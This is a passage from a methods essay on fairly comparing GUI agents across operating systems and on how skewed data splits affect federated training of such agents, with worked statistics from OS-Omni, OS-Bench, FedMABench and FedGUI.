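| System B | 20 of 25 (80%) | 30 of 75 (40%) | 50% | 60% |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of task types. The standardised rate is the usual weighted sum over task types, with the same weights for both platforms.

In this example, the gap disappears whatever weights are used, but the choice of weights usually matters. If the agent scored only 60% on System B's office tasks, the standardised gap would be 15 points if office tasks made up three quarters of the weight and 5 points if they made up one quarter. When the choice matters, evaluators should also publish the gap for each task type.

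### How much overlap standardisation needs

Standardisation requires every task type with a positive weight to have tasks on both platforms. If one suite has no email tasks, evaluators can compare the platforms only on the task types that both suites include. Having very few tasks of a type is almost as bad, because one lucky success can get a large weight.

In OS-Omni, the overlap in apps varies greatly between pairs of platforms. macOS and iOS share seven of the custom apps and have the same number of tasks for each, 27 in total, so evaluators could compare the two systems on those tasks without weighting. Linux and iOS share only one custom app, OpenShop, with two tasks on Linux and four on iOS. They also share the messenger Delta Chat, but most of their other apps differ. Standardising by individual app is therefore practical for macOS and iOS, but Linux and iOS would need broader categories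 such as "calendar" or "notes".

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in models that make predictions about people. It shows that even the best possible model can be less accurate for some groups, because those groups contain more cases that are hard to predict. Equal accuracy is therefore an unreliable test of fairness, and unequal accuracy doesn't prove that the model treats a group badly.

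To correct for this, they reweight the whole population to resemble one group in some property V, then compare its result with that group's own. In the invented example, all 200 tasks together have a 50% success rate after reweighting to System B's mix of task types. This equals System B's own rate, so the type of task explains its low score. In statistical terms, the outcome is independent of the group once V is known.

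A difference of zero still doesn't mean that the agent performs well. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish cases that are hard for any model from cases that this model handles badly. The invented agent completes only 40% of email tasks on both systems, possibly because its developers trained it on too few of them. Standardisation shows that System B didn't cause the gap, but the agent still works poorly for someone who mainly uses email.

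The method also fails when the groups barely overlap. If every app exists on only one platform, the app identifies the platform, so controlling for the app appears to explain any difference, even one that the operating system caused. Pfohl and colleagues describe this as separable subgroups.

They recommend choosing V from knowledge of what causes what. Type of app is a sensible choice because evaluators set it before the agent starts. The number of steps the agent took is a bad choice because picker wheels on iOS, for example, may cause extra steps. Comparing only runs of equal length would then hide part of the problem that evaluators want to measure.

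### A different harness

To find out whether the harness caused a gap, evaluators can change one part of it and rerun the same model on the same tasks. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) did this on 361 Linux tasks from OSWorld, comparing an existing interface, CUA Driver, with the paper's own, which lets the agent combine code, the accessibility tree and screenshots. All four models improved with the new interface, Claude Opus 5.5 by 2.9 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12.9. If a suite used one interface on Linux and the other on Windows, the difference could easily look like a platform gap.

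Much of Gemini 3.8 Flash's improvement came on tasks where it had run out of steps with CUA Driver. It reached the 100-step limit on 148 tasks with CUA Driver and on 93 with the new interface, while Claude never reached it with CUA Driver. Evaluators should count how often runs hit the limit on each platform. This matters in OS-Omni because an agent can do less in one step on iOS than on a desktop. If many iOS runs reach the 300-step limit, rerunning them with a higher limit would show how much of the gap comes from the limit.

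The action format is another possible cause, because models may have more practice with OS-Omni's Python commands for desktops than with its structured objects for iOS. Shen and colleagues' environment also supports structured actions on desktops. If Linux scores dropped when agents used structured actions, the format would explain part of the gap.

Terminal access could also favour one platform. OS-Omni's prompts, for example, forbid it on Windows but not on Linux. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent on Linux that opened a terminal to change Chrome's language to Korean, a task that OSWorld's annotators had labelled impossible. Evaluators can search the recorded runs for terminal use and repeat those tasks with the terminal banned.

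If agents seem to click in the wrong places, evaluators can add numbered marks to the screenshot so that the agent chooses a number instead of a coordinate. If the marks improve results on iOS but not on Linux, that would suggest agents have trouble locating controls on iOS. If the marks don't help, planning or input problems are a more likely cause, although Shen and colleagues caution that marks can clutter the screen and draw agents towards irrelevant controls.

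### A faulty checker

A checker can reject correct work or accept wrong work. If it wrongly rejects a share f of correct results and wrongly accepts a share a of incorrect ones, an agent with a true success rate s gets a measured rate of

$$m = s(1-f) + (1-s)a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{m-a}{1-f-a}$$

To estimate f and a, evaluators can have people examine a random sample of passed and failed runs from each platform. They need both kinds because reviewing failures alone can only raise the score. In Qian's audit, about 11% of failed runs had been wrongly rejected. At that rate, three of Claude's 28 iOS failures would really be successes, and its score would rise from 41.7% to 47.9%.

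The human results limit how much of the gap checker errors can explain. The protocol by Shen and colleagues calls for the same programs to check people's and agents' work. If the iOS checkers accepted 75.2% of people's attempts and rarely accept wrong work, they can't reject more than about a quarter of correct results. Claude's true iOS rate would then be at most about 55%, still 30 points below its measured Linux rate. This assumes the checkers are equally likely to reject correct work by agents and by people. They might reject more of the agents' correct work if, for example, an app takes a few seconds to save its data and agents stop sooner than people do. Several iOS checkers repeat their check for a short time to avoid this error.

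OS-Omni's checkers can return "undetermined" or "error" instead of a pass or a fail. Reviewers can override a result when an automatic check can't cover every acceptable answer, but Shen and colleagues require a written reason for each override. Publishing the number of overrides, undetermined results and errors for each platform would show whether reviewers or checkers passed agents more readily on some platforms than on others.

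Wrong answer keys can matter as much as faulty programs. Andreux and colleagues corrected 71 of the 812 tasks in WebArena, an older web benchmark, fixing errors that ranged from spelling mistakes to a wrong order count. Their agent scored 69.6% with the corrections and 67.4% without them. A difference of a few points can decide a close ranking but can't account for a 40-point gap.

### What the failed runs look like

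Reading failed runs can narrow down the cause further. For the runs they inspect, Shen and colleagues record the first step where the agent was no longer on any plausible route to a solution. This step is more useful than the last one, because an agent that misreads a date early may do everything else correctly. They divide failures into eight types.

| Type of failure | Typical sign | Where it is most visible |
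|---|---|---|
| Locating controls | Clicks the button or cell next to the right one | Crowded documents, diagrams, mobile settings |
| Reading the screen | Misreads text or labels | Forms, calendars, reference managers |
| Keeping track | Forgets copied values or repeats a finished step | Tasks with several apps |
| Saving | Makes the edit but doesn't save, send or confirm it | Office, mail and shopping apps |
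| Timing and dialogs | Acts too early or ignores a permission request | Mobile apps, browsers, app launches |
| Input | Types in the wrong field or behind the keyboard | Text entry on Android, iOS, macOS and Windows |
| Transfer | Moves the wrong or an incomplete file | Cross-device workflows |
| Benchmark system | Fails for reasons outside the agent | Counted separately |

In OpenBank, for example, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In OpenTrip, another agent made five bookings but duplicated one and left one out. Both agents could operate their apps but lost track of what they had done, which could happen on any platform.

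Linux is the only operating system missing from the table's row on input failures. That fits the agents' high Linux scores, but the table doesn't show how common each type of failure is on each platform. Evaluators could count the types in random samples of Linux and iOS failures of equal size. Many iOS failures with keyboards and dialogs would suggest that iOS controls are the problem. If agents mostly failed on iOS because they lost information, longer or more complicated tasks would be a better explanation.

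### Less training exposure

Evaluators often attribute a gap to lack of training data once they have ruled out other causes. Ruling out other causes is weak evidence, because the remaining gap also includes the effects of anything they didn't measure. The strong test is to tune the same model with and without data from the platform, which outsiders can't do with commercial models.

The custom apps in OS-Omni are a partial substitute. No model could have practised on OpenBank, one of these apps, on any platform before its release, although models may know the real banking apps it imitates. The apps also keep the same data on every system. So if an agent does worse in the iOS version of an app than in the macOS version, the cause is probably not unfamiliarity with that app, though it could be unfamiliarity with iOS controls in general.

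*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests that more directly, with 3,483 questions about 292 apps on the same six platforms. The questions cover what a marked button does, which screen will follow a marked click, and the order of the steps in a task. Because the buttons and clicks are marked, the model doesn't have to locate them, and the multiple-choice format limits how much it has to plan. Models could generally identify what buttons do but were worse at recognising the state of the system, predicting the effects of actions and judging whether a task was complete.

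If a model answers far fewer iOS questions correctly than Linux ones, missing knowledge becomes a more likely cause of its live failures. If it does equally well on both, evaluators should look more closely at how it carries out actions. But the scores need an adjustment before anyone compares platforms. When the model has to say which kind of action led from one screen to the next, it chooses from seven actions on desktops and four on phones. Random guessing would therefore get 14% right on desktops and 25% on phones. With a guessing rate of c, evaluators can use

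$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

which is zero for guessing and one for a perfect score. Even an adjusted gap shows only that the model lacks the knowledge. It may have seen plenty of iOS screenshots and learned little from them.

### Scores from separate benchmarks

All these problems get worse when each platform's score comes from a different benchmark. Andreux and colleagues present Surfer 2 as an agent for web, desktop and mobile, and support this with results from four benchmarks.

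| Benchmark | Platform | Tasks | Model choosing the actions | Who or what judges success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Live websites | 590 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Three GPT-4o judges | 97.1% |
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 812 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Programs and five GPT-4.1 judges | 69.6% |
| OSWorld | Linux desktop | 369 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Programs | 60.1% |
| AndroidWorld | Android | 116 | o3 | Programs | 87.1% |

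Surfer 2 scores 27 points higher on Android than on Linux, but a gap of this size can easily come from the choice of benchmark. Its two web scores differ by 27.5 points on the same platform. The Android agent also used a different model and had 150 steps, while on OSWorld, the Linux benchmark, the agent's memory was cleared after 100 steps and it then continued from where it was.

The four scores do support Andreux and colleagues' main claim that their system beat earlier ones on each benchmark. Each comparison uses the same benchmark, though the versions of the tasks and judges sometimes differ.

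Wang and colleagues remove one source of confusion by using GPT-5.4 with the same interface on all three desktop systems. It scored 70.1% on 360 Linux tasks from OSWorld, 80.9% on 111 Windows tasks from Windows Agent Arena, and 89.3% (25 of 28) on macOS tasks from MacAgentBench. It did best on macOS and worst on Linux, the reverse of the leading models' results in OS-Omni.

The choice of tasks is a likely reason. Agents can complete many MacAgentBench tasks with scripts, so Wang and colleagues picked 28 that require the graphical interface. These tasks all use Clock, Safari, System Settings or Contacts, and the researchers call them relatively straightforward for the model. The sample is also small, so the true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from 73% to 96%. On WeaveBench, a set of longer tasks that also runs on Linux, GPT-5.4 scored 53.3%, though it used a lower reasoning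 setting and a model judged the results.

The new interface beat CUA Driver on each system, by 7.7 points on Linux, 9.0 points on Windows and one task on macOS. Evaluators whose benchmarks differ between systems should only compare agents on the same tasks.

### OS-Bench: coding agents on Linux and Windows

*OS-BENCH* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is instead a single benchmark for two systems, Linux and Windows. It tests coding agents, which edit programs through commands and files instead of clicking on a screen, but comparing platforms poses the same problem. The researchers took 111 open-source projects that run on both systems and removed code that one of the systems needs. The agent works on that system and has to restore the missing functions. Its changes count only if they pass the tests there and don't break the program on the other system.

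Of the 140 tasks, 91 restore Linux support and 49 restore Windows support. The best result was 26.4% on Linux, by Claude Opus 4.8 with the OpenHands harness, and 20.4% on Windows, by GPT-5.6 Sol with the Win-agent harness. All six models did worse on Windows than with their best Linux harness, but Jin and colleagues point out that the gap combines differences in tasks, models and harnesses.

The harness alone can make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 11.0% of the Linux tasks with SWE-agent and 23.1% with OpenHands. None of the three Linux harnesses works in the Windows environment, so the fairest comparison is between Win-agent and SWE-agent, which have similar tools. Results are also published by programming language, so the last column below can weight both systems' results by the benchmark's overall mix of languages (9 tasks in C or C++, 34 in C#, 38 in Go and 59 in Rust).

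| Model | Linux, SWE-agent | Windows, Win-agent | Raw gap | Gap with the same languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.7% | 20.4% | −1.7 points | −4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.3% | 16.3% | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.9% | 10.2% | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.9% | 4.1% | 16.8 | 15.9 |

With similar tools, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Windows. Only DeepSeek's gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and the mix of programming languages accounts for almost none of it. Claude's result shows how much a few tasks can change a standardised gap. Claude solved one of the two Windows tasks in C or C++, which adds 3.2 points to its standardised Windows rate. Without those languages, its standardised gap would be 10.0 points instead of 6.1.

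The scoring rule matters even more than the languages. If changes only had to work on the target system, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 47.3% on Linux with SWE-agent and 26.5% on Windows, a gap of almost 21 points. When changes have to work on both systems, Windows has a small lead instead. Most of the changes that passed on Linux had no confirmed pass on Windows, and Jin and colleagues caution that the totals don't show why. Some changes probably broke the Windows version, but a test run that failed for other reasons would also count against the agent.

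Evaluators could also make a closer comparison of the two systems by using only the 29 projects in the benchmark that have one task in each direction, which gives 58 tasks. Both sides would then have the same projects and languages, although the amount of removed code could still differ.

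## Comparing skewed with balanced splits

Researchers can test whether the distribution of training data affects performance on each platform by training a model once on a balanced split and once on a skewed one, then comparing the scores. But papers use "skewed" for test tasks, training data and held-out groups, and the gap between the skewed and balanced scores measures something different in each case.

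### Three kinds of skew

A skewed test suite has many more tasks in some groups than in others. If evaluators score one agent on a skewed suite and on a balanced one with similar tasks in each group, the difference between the scores comes entirely from how much each group counts toward the total. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's total score drops when iOS tasks replace Linux ones, but this isn't evidence that it copes badly with change.

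To measure the effect of skewed training data, researchers train one model on a skewed split and another on a balanced split, then test both on the same tasks. The whole collection may be skewed, with nine Windows recordings for every macOS one, for example. Balancing it at the same total size adds macOS data and removes Windows data, so the difference in scores combines a gain on one system with a loss on the other. The collection may also be balanced overall while each of several participants holds data from only one platform. The difference then shows how much dividing the data that way lowers scores under one particular training method.

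A held-out group can also come from a rare part of the data, as in GUI Odyssey's app split. The gap between the random-split and held-out scores then reflects both the effect of unfamiliar apps and any difference in difficulty.

| What is skewed | Agent | Test tasks | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Same | Same kinds, other proportions | Effect of the weights |
| Total training mix | Trained twice | Same | Effect of more data for some groups and less for others |
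| Division among participants | Trained twice | Same | Cost of the division under one training method |
| Choice of held-out group | Usually trained twice | Different | Lack of practice plus any difference in difficulty |

A small performance loss from skewed training doesn't show that an agent will work on a new platform. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between performance on new data from participants in training and performance on data from people who did not participate. In a typical skewed split, every platform in the test belongs to a participant in training.

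### Training one model without pooling the data

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model while keeping their data to themselves. A participant might be a phone user or a company. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own data and return the changed model, and the server combines the results. The basic algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, weights each returned model by the amount of data behind it:

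$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in P_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in P_t} n_j}\, \theta_t^{(k)}$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of participants in round t, $n_k$ is the number of examples that participant k holds, and $\theta_t^{(k)}$ contains the model parameters it sends back.

In a balanced split, which researchers call IID (independent and identically distributed), each participant's data has the same mix as the whole collection. In a skewed split, one participant may have only phone recordings and another only desktop recordings, so each trains the model towards its own device's tasks. Averaging the resulting models can produce a worse model than training on all the data together.

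Jimenez G., Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, measure how different two participants' data are with the Hellinger distance. For group shares p and q, it is

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_g \left(\sqrt{p_g} - \sqrt{q_g}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for participants with no group in common. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.4% as the distance between participants rose from 0 to 0.5, and to 43.2% at a distance of 0.9. In *PFedMA* (2026), a system that assigns questions to expert AI agents, accuracy also fell steadily as skew increased, from 0.744 to 0.611.

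The distance depends on which labels researchers count. A phone user and a desktop user have a distance of 1 by platform, but both mostly click, type and scroll, so their distance by type of action would be much smaller. *Rethinking Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that participants' data may not differ much even when a split skews their labels. In its experiments, when two participants had half their labels in common, whether a participant benefited from collaborating also depended on how similar their images were.

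### FedMABench: the same recordings dealt out differently

In *FedMABench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this design to Android agents. They divided the same recordings from AndroidControl and Android in the Wild among participants in several ways. In the main experiments, they tuned the open model Qwen2-VL-7B for ten rounds, usually with three participants per round. The table shows FedAvg's step accuracy with five participants.

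| What differs between participants | Balanced | Uneven mix | Two groups each | One group each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App categories (five, with 52 apps) | 50.1% | 47.1% | 43.8% | 49.6% |
| Apps (five) | 52.8% | 49.8% | 49.0% | 48.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that differences in apps matter more than differences in categories. The app result is fairly consistent across the seven training algorithms in their tables, which lost 3.0 to 5.1 points. In a larger test with 30 apps and 30 participants, FedAvg lost only 1.5 points.

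The category result is harder to explain. Giving each participant a single category lowered the score by 0.4 points, while the milder skew of two categories each lowered it by 6.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained on separate categories learn features common to all of them, but that should also help participants with two categories. The large drop may come from how the apps were divided among participants, or from which participants happened to take part in each round.

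Scores in this benchmark can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to skew. FedAvg scores 50.9% in one table and 43.8% in another, apparently on the same 1,000 balanced recordings, while the comparison models have identical scores in both. That 7.1-point difference is larger than any of FedAvg's losses in the table above.

### FedGUI: six datasets and a fixed test

Wenhao Wang, who led FedMABench, also led its successor, *FedGUI* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which covers several platforms. The team built six training datasets from nine sources of recorded demonstrations.

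| Dataset | What varies | Sources | Participants | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Mobile, web, desktop | AndroidControl, GUIAct, AgentSynth | 15 | 3,000 |
| Device | Five Android devices | GUI Odyssey | 5 | 2,500 |
| OS | Ubuntu, macOS, Windows | AgentSynth for Ubuntu, OmniAct for the others | 3 | 1,800 |
| Web | Source of web tasks | Mind2Web, GUIAct, OmniAct | 3 | 1,800 |
| Mobile | Source of Android tasks | AndroidControl, Android in the Wild, GUI Odyssey | 3 | 6,000 |
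| Full | Platform and source | All nine | 9 to 36 | 5,400 |

Each dataset comes in several splits, ranging from balanced to fully skewed, for a total of 29. Under platform skew, each participant holds data from one platform. Under source skew, each participant holds data from one source, and therefore from one platform.

Before building the training sets, Wang and colleagues set aside 100 recordings from each of the nine sources as a permanent test set. They then trained for 30 rounds, mostly with Qwen2-VL-7B. In each round, the server picked three participants at random to imitate users who are sometimes offline. Participants train and send only a small add-on to the model. For the related model Qwen3-VL-8B, this reduces the data sent per round from 16.5 gigabytes to 84 megabytes.

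FedGUI's "success rate" is the share of recorded steps that the model gets right, not the share of tasks it completes. A click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's diagonal from the recorded point. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, that is about 308 pixels, far enough that many clicks on the wrong button would count. The same rule applies to balanced and skewed splits, but it could still hide a loss of precision caused by skew.

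### What the means hide

The table gives FedAvg's results on the Full dataset with nine participants. The test covers one source per platform: AndroidControl for mobile, GUIAct for the web and AgentSynth for the desktop. The mean weights the three equally.

| Training split | Mobile | Web | Desktop | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30.86% | 43.84% | 40.53% | 38.39% |
| All sources, uneven shares | 30.96% | 37.50% | 41.91% | 36.79% |
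| Two platforms each | 30.50% | 40.12% | 39.54% | 36.72% |
| Two platforms each, uneven amounts | 30.02% | 39.64% | 40.17% | 36.61% |
| Platform skew | 33.84% | 40.58% | 26.14% | 33.52% |
| Platform skew, uneven sources | 34.29% | 36.05% | 28.63% | 32.99% |
| Source skew | 16.24% | 34.24% | 42.05% | 30.84% |

As expected, the means fall as the splits become more skewed. Under platform skew, the mean drops by 4.9 points, but the platforms differ widely. Mobile rises by 3.0 points, the web falls by 3.3 and the desktop falls by 14.4. Under source skew, mobile falls by 14.6 points and the web by 9.6, while the desktop rises by 1.5.

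Two of the paper's appendix tables swap FedAvg's source-skew and platform-skew results. The table above follows the main text because its pattern matches that of the other six algorithms in the appendix, which do worse on the desktop under platform skew and worse on mobile under source skew.

Wang and colleagues infer that the desktop is the platform most sensitive to skew, followed by the web and then mobile. The source-skew result fits this explanation poorly. Source skew also leaves every participant with a single platform, so if having only one platform made desktop tasks hard to learn, the desktop score should have fallen under source skew too. The Platform dataset provides a further check because it has its own platform-skewed split and uses the same three test sources.

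| Change from balanced to skewed, FedAvg | Mobile | Web | Desktop | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, platform skew | +3.0 points | −3.3 | −14.4 | −4.9 |
| Platform dataset, platform skew | −7.9 | +0.7 | +1.1 | −2.0 |
| Full dataset, source skew | −14.6 | −9.6 | +1.5 | −7.5 |

On the Platform dataset, the same kind of skew lowers performance on mobile and slightly raises it on desktop. The two datasets differ in their sources and number of participants, so their results need not match exactly. But the ranking of platforms by sensitivity doesn't hold in both, so it isn't general.

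### Who takes part in each round

The random choice of participants could produce such reversals. Suppose the nine participants in the Full dataset divide evenly into three for each platform. Under platform skew, the chance that a round of three includes all three platforms is

$$\frac{3 \times 3 \times 3}{\binom{9}{3}} = \frac{27}{84} \approx 32\%$$

and the chance that it includes no desktop participant is 24%. If the last few rounds happen to have few desktop participants, the final model may have drifted away from desktop tasks. In the balanced split, every round includes every platform whoever takes part.

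Source skew makes coverage even more uneven. Only one of the nine participants holds recordings from AndroidControl, the only source in the mobile test. That participant takes part in 10 of the 30 rounds on average, but could easily take part in as few as 5 or as many as 15.

*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) reports this kind of instability in image models. With 100 participants and a tenth of them in each round, accuracy fluctuated during training under most kinds of skew. In *OvA-LP* (2025), using fewer participants per round also slowed learning under extreme skew.

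In FedGUI, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by raising the number of participants per round from three to 12 and measuring the mean success rate each time.

| Participants per round | Balanced | Source skew | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.77% | 23.85% | 3.9 points |
| 6 | 28.10% | 25.15% | 3.0 |
| 9 | 28.27% | 27.60% | 0.7 |
| 12 | 28.68% | 28.08% | 0.6 |

With 12 participants, the gap almost disappears. The model may also have trained on more data in each round, but that can't be the main reason, since the balanced score rose by only 0.9 points while the skewed score rose by 4.2. Most of the apparent effect of source skew in this experiment therefore came from rounds that left out many sources.

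Wang and colleagues don't state the total number of participants here, but it was probably 27, because two of the balanced scores match scores listed elsewhere for 27 participants. If there were 27 and three of them held each source, a given source would be missing from 69% of rounds with three participants and 16% of rounds with 12.

The experiment covers only source skew, and nobody has published an equivalent for platform skew. A separate experiment varied the total number of participants, but its results are hard to use because the web and desktop scores are identical to two decimal places in every row with 18 or more participants. At least one of the two columns is probably a copying error.

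The fixed number of rounds may also put skewed training at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, Jimenez G. and colleagues found that FedAvg needed five rounds to reach 90% of its best accuracy with balanced data and 15 rounds at the highest level of skew. If GUI agents behave similarly, longer training would reduce the performance loss seen after 30 rounds, but Wang and colleagues report results only at the end of training.

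### Platform or source?

FedGUI's abstract names platform and operating system as the most influential kinds of difference between participants. In the Platform dataset, however, all mobile data comes from AndroidControl, all web data from GUIAct and all desktop data from AgentSynth, so a participant with data from only one platform also has data from only one source. The sources differ in how the data was collected. For example, people recorded the AndroidControl tasks, while a program generated the AgentSynth ones. An analysis of this dataset alone therefore cannot separate the effect of platform from that of source.

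The operating system comparison has the same weakness, because its Ubuntu recordings come from AgentSynth and its macOS and Windows recordings come from OmniAct. Wang and colleagues report that skew by operating system causes much larger drops than skew by device, but they show the results only in a chart.

The source of the data can matter a great deal even when the platform stays the same. In a comparison with 15 participants, Wang and colleagues trained only on web data and tested on all three web sources. FedAvg's mean fell from 30.6% in the balanced split to 16.5% under source skew. This 14-point loss is nearly three times the loss from platform skew on the Full dataset.

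| FedAvg, one platform at a time | Balanced | Source skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: Mind2Web | 5.18% | 6.77% | +1.6 points |
| Web: GUIAct | 32.79% | 13.04% | −19.8 |
| Web: OmniAct | 53.77% | 29.81% | −24.0 |
| Mobile: AndroidControl | 42.19% | 23.98% | −18.2 |
| Mobile: Android in the Wild | 52.19% | 47.60% | −4.6 |
| Mobile: GUI Odyssey | 55.29% | 60.10% | +4.8 |

These results also come from three participants per round, so uneven coverage could explain much of the loss. The platform results have the same limitation, so researchers can't treat the drop from platforms as real while dismissing the drop from sources as a sampling accident.

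The Full dataset is better suited to separating the effects of source and platform, because each platform has three sources. Source skew lowered scores more than platform skew did with every algorithm that Wang and colleagues tested. But participants under source skew also have only one platform, so this doesn't show that source is the stronger factor on its own. Scores dropped a further 2.7 to 5.1 points from platform skew to source skew, about as much as they dropped from the balanced split to platform skew.

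### The training algorithm changes the answer

FedAvg is one of seven algorithms in FedGUI. FedProx, for example, penalises participants for moving far from the shared model. In FedYogi and FedAdam, the server adjusts the size of the update for each parameter separately. The table shows how the mean success rate changes from balanced to skewed training.

| Algorithm | Platform skew, Platform dataset | Platform skew, Full dataset | Device skew |
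|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −2.0 points | −4.9 | −8.5 |
| FedProx | −2.2 | −4.6 | −3.9 |
| SCAFFOLD | −2.3 | −4.6 | −3.0 |
| FedAvgM | −0.9 | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| FedAdagrad | −12.3 | −2.2 | −3.3 |
| FedYogi | +0.6 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| FedAdam | −2.2 | −4.8 | +1.9 |

With FedYogi, platform skew does not lower the mean on the Platform dataset (44.16% to 44.73%), but it lowers it from 48.14% to 43.62% on the Full dataset. With FedAdagrad, the loss is large on the Platform dataset and small on the Full dataset. The effect of platform skew therefore depends on both the algorithm and the dataset, so any report of it needs to name both.

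The choice of algorithm can also matter more than the skew. On the Full dataset, FedYogi under platform skew beats FedAvg on balanced data by 5.2 points. Similarly, in *Fed-SE* (2025), agents learned in five different environments, and a method designed for such differences raised average task success by about 18% compared with FedAvg.

The device results don't fit the claim that platforms matter most, at least with FedAvg. All recordings in the Device dataset come from one source, GUI Odyssey. FedAvg's score still fell from 66.29% in the balanced split to 62.26% with uneven shares, 61.86% when each participant had only some of the devices, and 57.81% when each had only one device.

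| FedAvg by device | Balanced | Device skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 7 Pro | 66.15% | 52.38% | −13.8 points |
| Pixel 8 Pro | 70.00% | 66.36% | −3.6 |
| Small phone | 63.71% | 55.43% | −8.3 |
| Medium phone | 70.99% | 60.31% | −10.7 |
| Pixel Tablet | 60.61% | 54.55% | −6.1 |

FedAvg lost 8.5 points to device skew, more than either of its losses from platform skew. As a share of the balanced score, the loss is about the same as the one from platform skew on the Full dataset, at 13%. Much of it comes from the Pixel 7 Pro, where FedProx and SCAFFOLD both scored 68.46% under the same skew. If FedAvg had matched them there, its mean would have dropped by 5.3 points. The other six algorithms lost at most 3.9 points to device skew, and FedAdam did slightly better with it.

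### Large differences between apps, small losses from skew

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues skewed the web data so that each participant's data came mostly from one type of website. The mean success rate fell only from 47.68% with the balanced split to 45.92%, even though the balanced model's success rate ranged from 25.45% on transport sites to 71.54% on education sites.

The 46-point range is a level difference, and the 1.8-point drop is a loss under shift. Transport sites are hard for the agent even when every participant has some transport data, so spreading that data more evenly would not fix this. A developer would do better to examine the agent's errors on those sites.

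The mean loss is small, but the results again varied somewhat. Success fell by 6.1 points on game sites and rose by 3.6 points on finance sites. Each split had only one training run, so either change could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues take the small mean loss as evidence that differences between applications matter less than differences between platforms. The result supports that view, since the mean loss was 1.8 points, compared with 4.9 points for platform skew on the Full dataset. The comparison would be stronger if the two experiments had used the same participants, test tasks and amount of data.

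### What the results do support

The strongest evidence that platforms matter comes from models trained on only one platform. Using the source-skewed split, Wang and colleagues trained FedAvg separately on each platform's three participants, leaving out the other six.

| Training data | Mobile | Web | Desktop | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile only | 40.21% | 23.91% | 8.58% | 24.23% |
| Web only | 5.16% | 43.66% | 11.89% | 20.24% |
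| Desktop only | 10.17% | 2.90% | 54.63% | 22.57% |
| All platforms, source skew | 16.24% | 34.24% | 42.05% | 30.84% |
| All data in one place | 44.31% | 48.73% | 54.91% | 49.32% |

A model trained only on desktop data gets 2.90% of web steps right. Adding participants from the other platforms raises that to 34.24%, even under the most skewed split. Federated training therefore helps a great deal when an agent has to work on several platforms, as Wang and colleagues rightly emphasise. The shared model scores between 6 and 33 points higher than the single-platform models on platforms they weren't trained on. The choice of participants might explain the smaller gains, but probably not the three gains of 30 points or more.

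The benefit is smaller or absent for someone who uses one platform. The desktop-only model beats the shared, source-skewed model by 12.6 points on desktop tasks. Part of this advantage comes from more training, because the three desktop participants take part in every round when they train alone but in only about a third of rounds when they train with six others.

The Full dataset also supports a more modest version of the paper's conclusion, that platform skew usually does some harm with three participants per round. All seven algorithms lost between 2.2 and 4.9 points under platform skew, even though each platform had several sources. But the seven results may not be independent. If the researchers used the same random sequence of participants for every algorithm, an unlucky sequence would have affected all of them.

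Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between FedAvg runs was 0.73 points with balanced data and 2.24 at the highest level of skew, according to Jimenez G. and colleagues. If FedGUI's means vary as much, the difference between one balanced and one skewed run has a 95% margin of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{0.73^2 + 2.24^2} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

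That is almost as large as FedAvg's 4.9-point loss from platform skew. The assumption is rough, since image classifiers and GUI agents may vary by different amounts. On a dataset of forest types, the standard deviation with the same level of skew was 8.7 points.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference between skewed and balanced training can be attributed to platforms only if little else changes. Six conditions would achieve most of this.

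1. **The same total data.** Both splits should contain the same recordings, and training should use equal numbers of steps from each group. Equal numbers of recordings are not enough, because a recording in FedGUI's Device dataset has 15 steps on average and one in its OS dataset has three. In FedMABench, giving participants equal numbers of recordings but unequal numbers of steps lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 43.8% to 40.6%.

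2. **The same test tasks.** A harder test for one split would look like a cost of skew. FedGUI's permanent test set meets this condition. Researchers should also choose the number of rounds and other settings on separate validation tasks.

3. **Equal coverage in each round.** With three platforms and three participants per round, the server can pick one participant from each platform at no extra cost. With nine sources, it would need nine participants per round or a fixed rotation. Random participation is still worth testing, since real users do go offline, but its effect should appear as a separate result.

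4. **Several random seeds.** Each seed should give a new division of the data and a new sequence of participants. Five runs of each split would cut the 4.6-point margin above to about 2.1 points. One FedGUI round with Qwen2-VL-7B takes about 18 minutes, so ten runs of 30 rounds would take almost four days on the same hardware.

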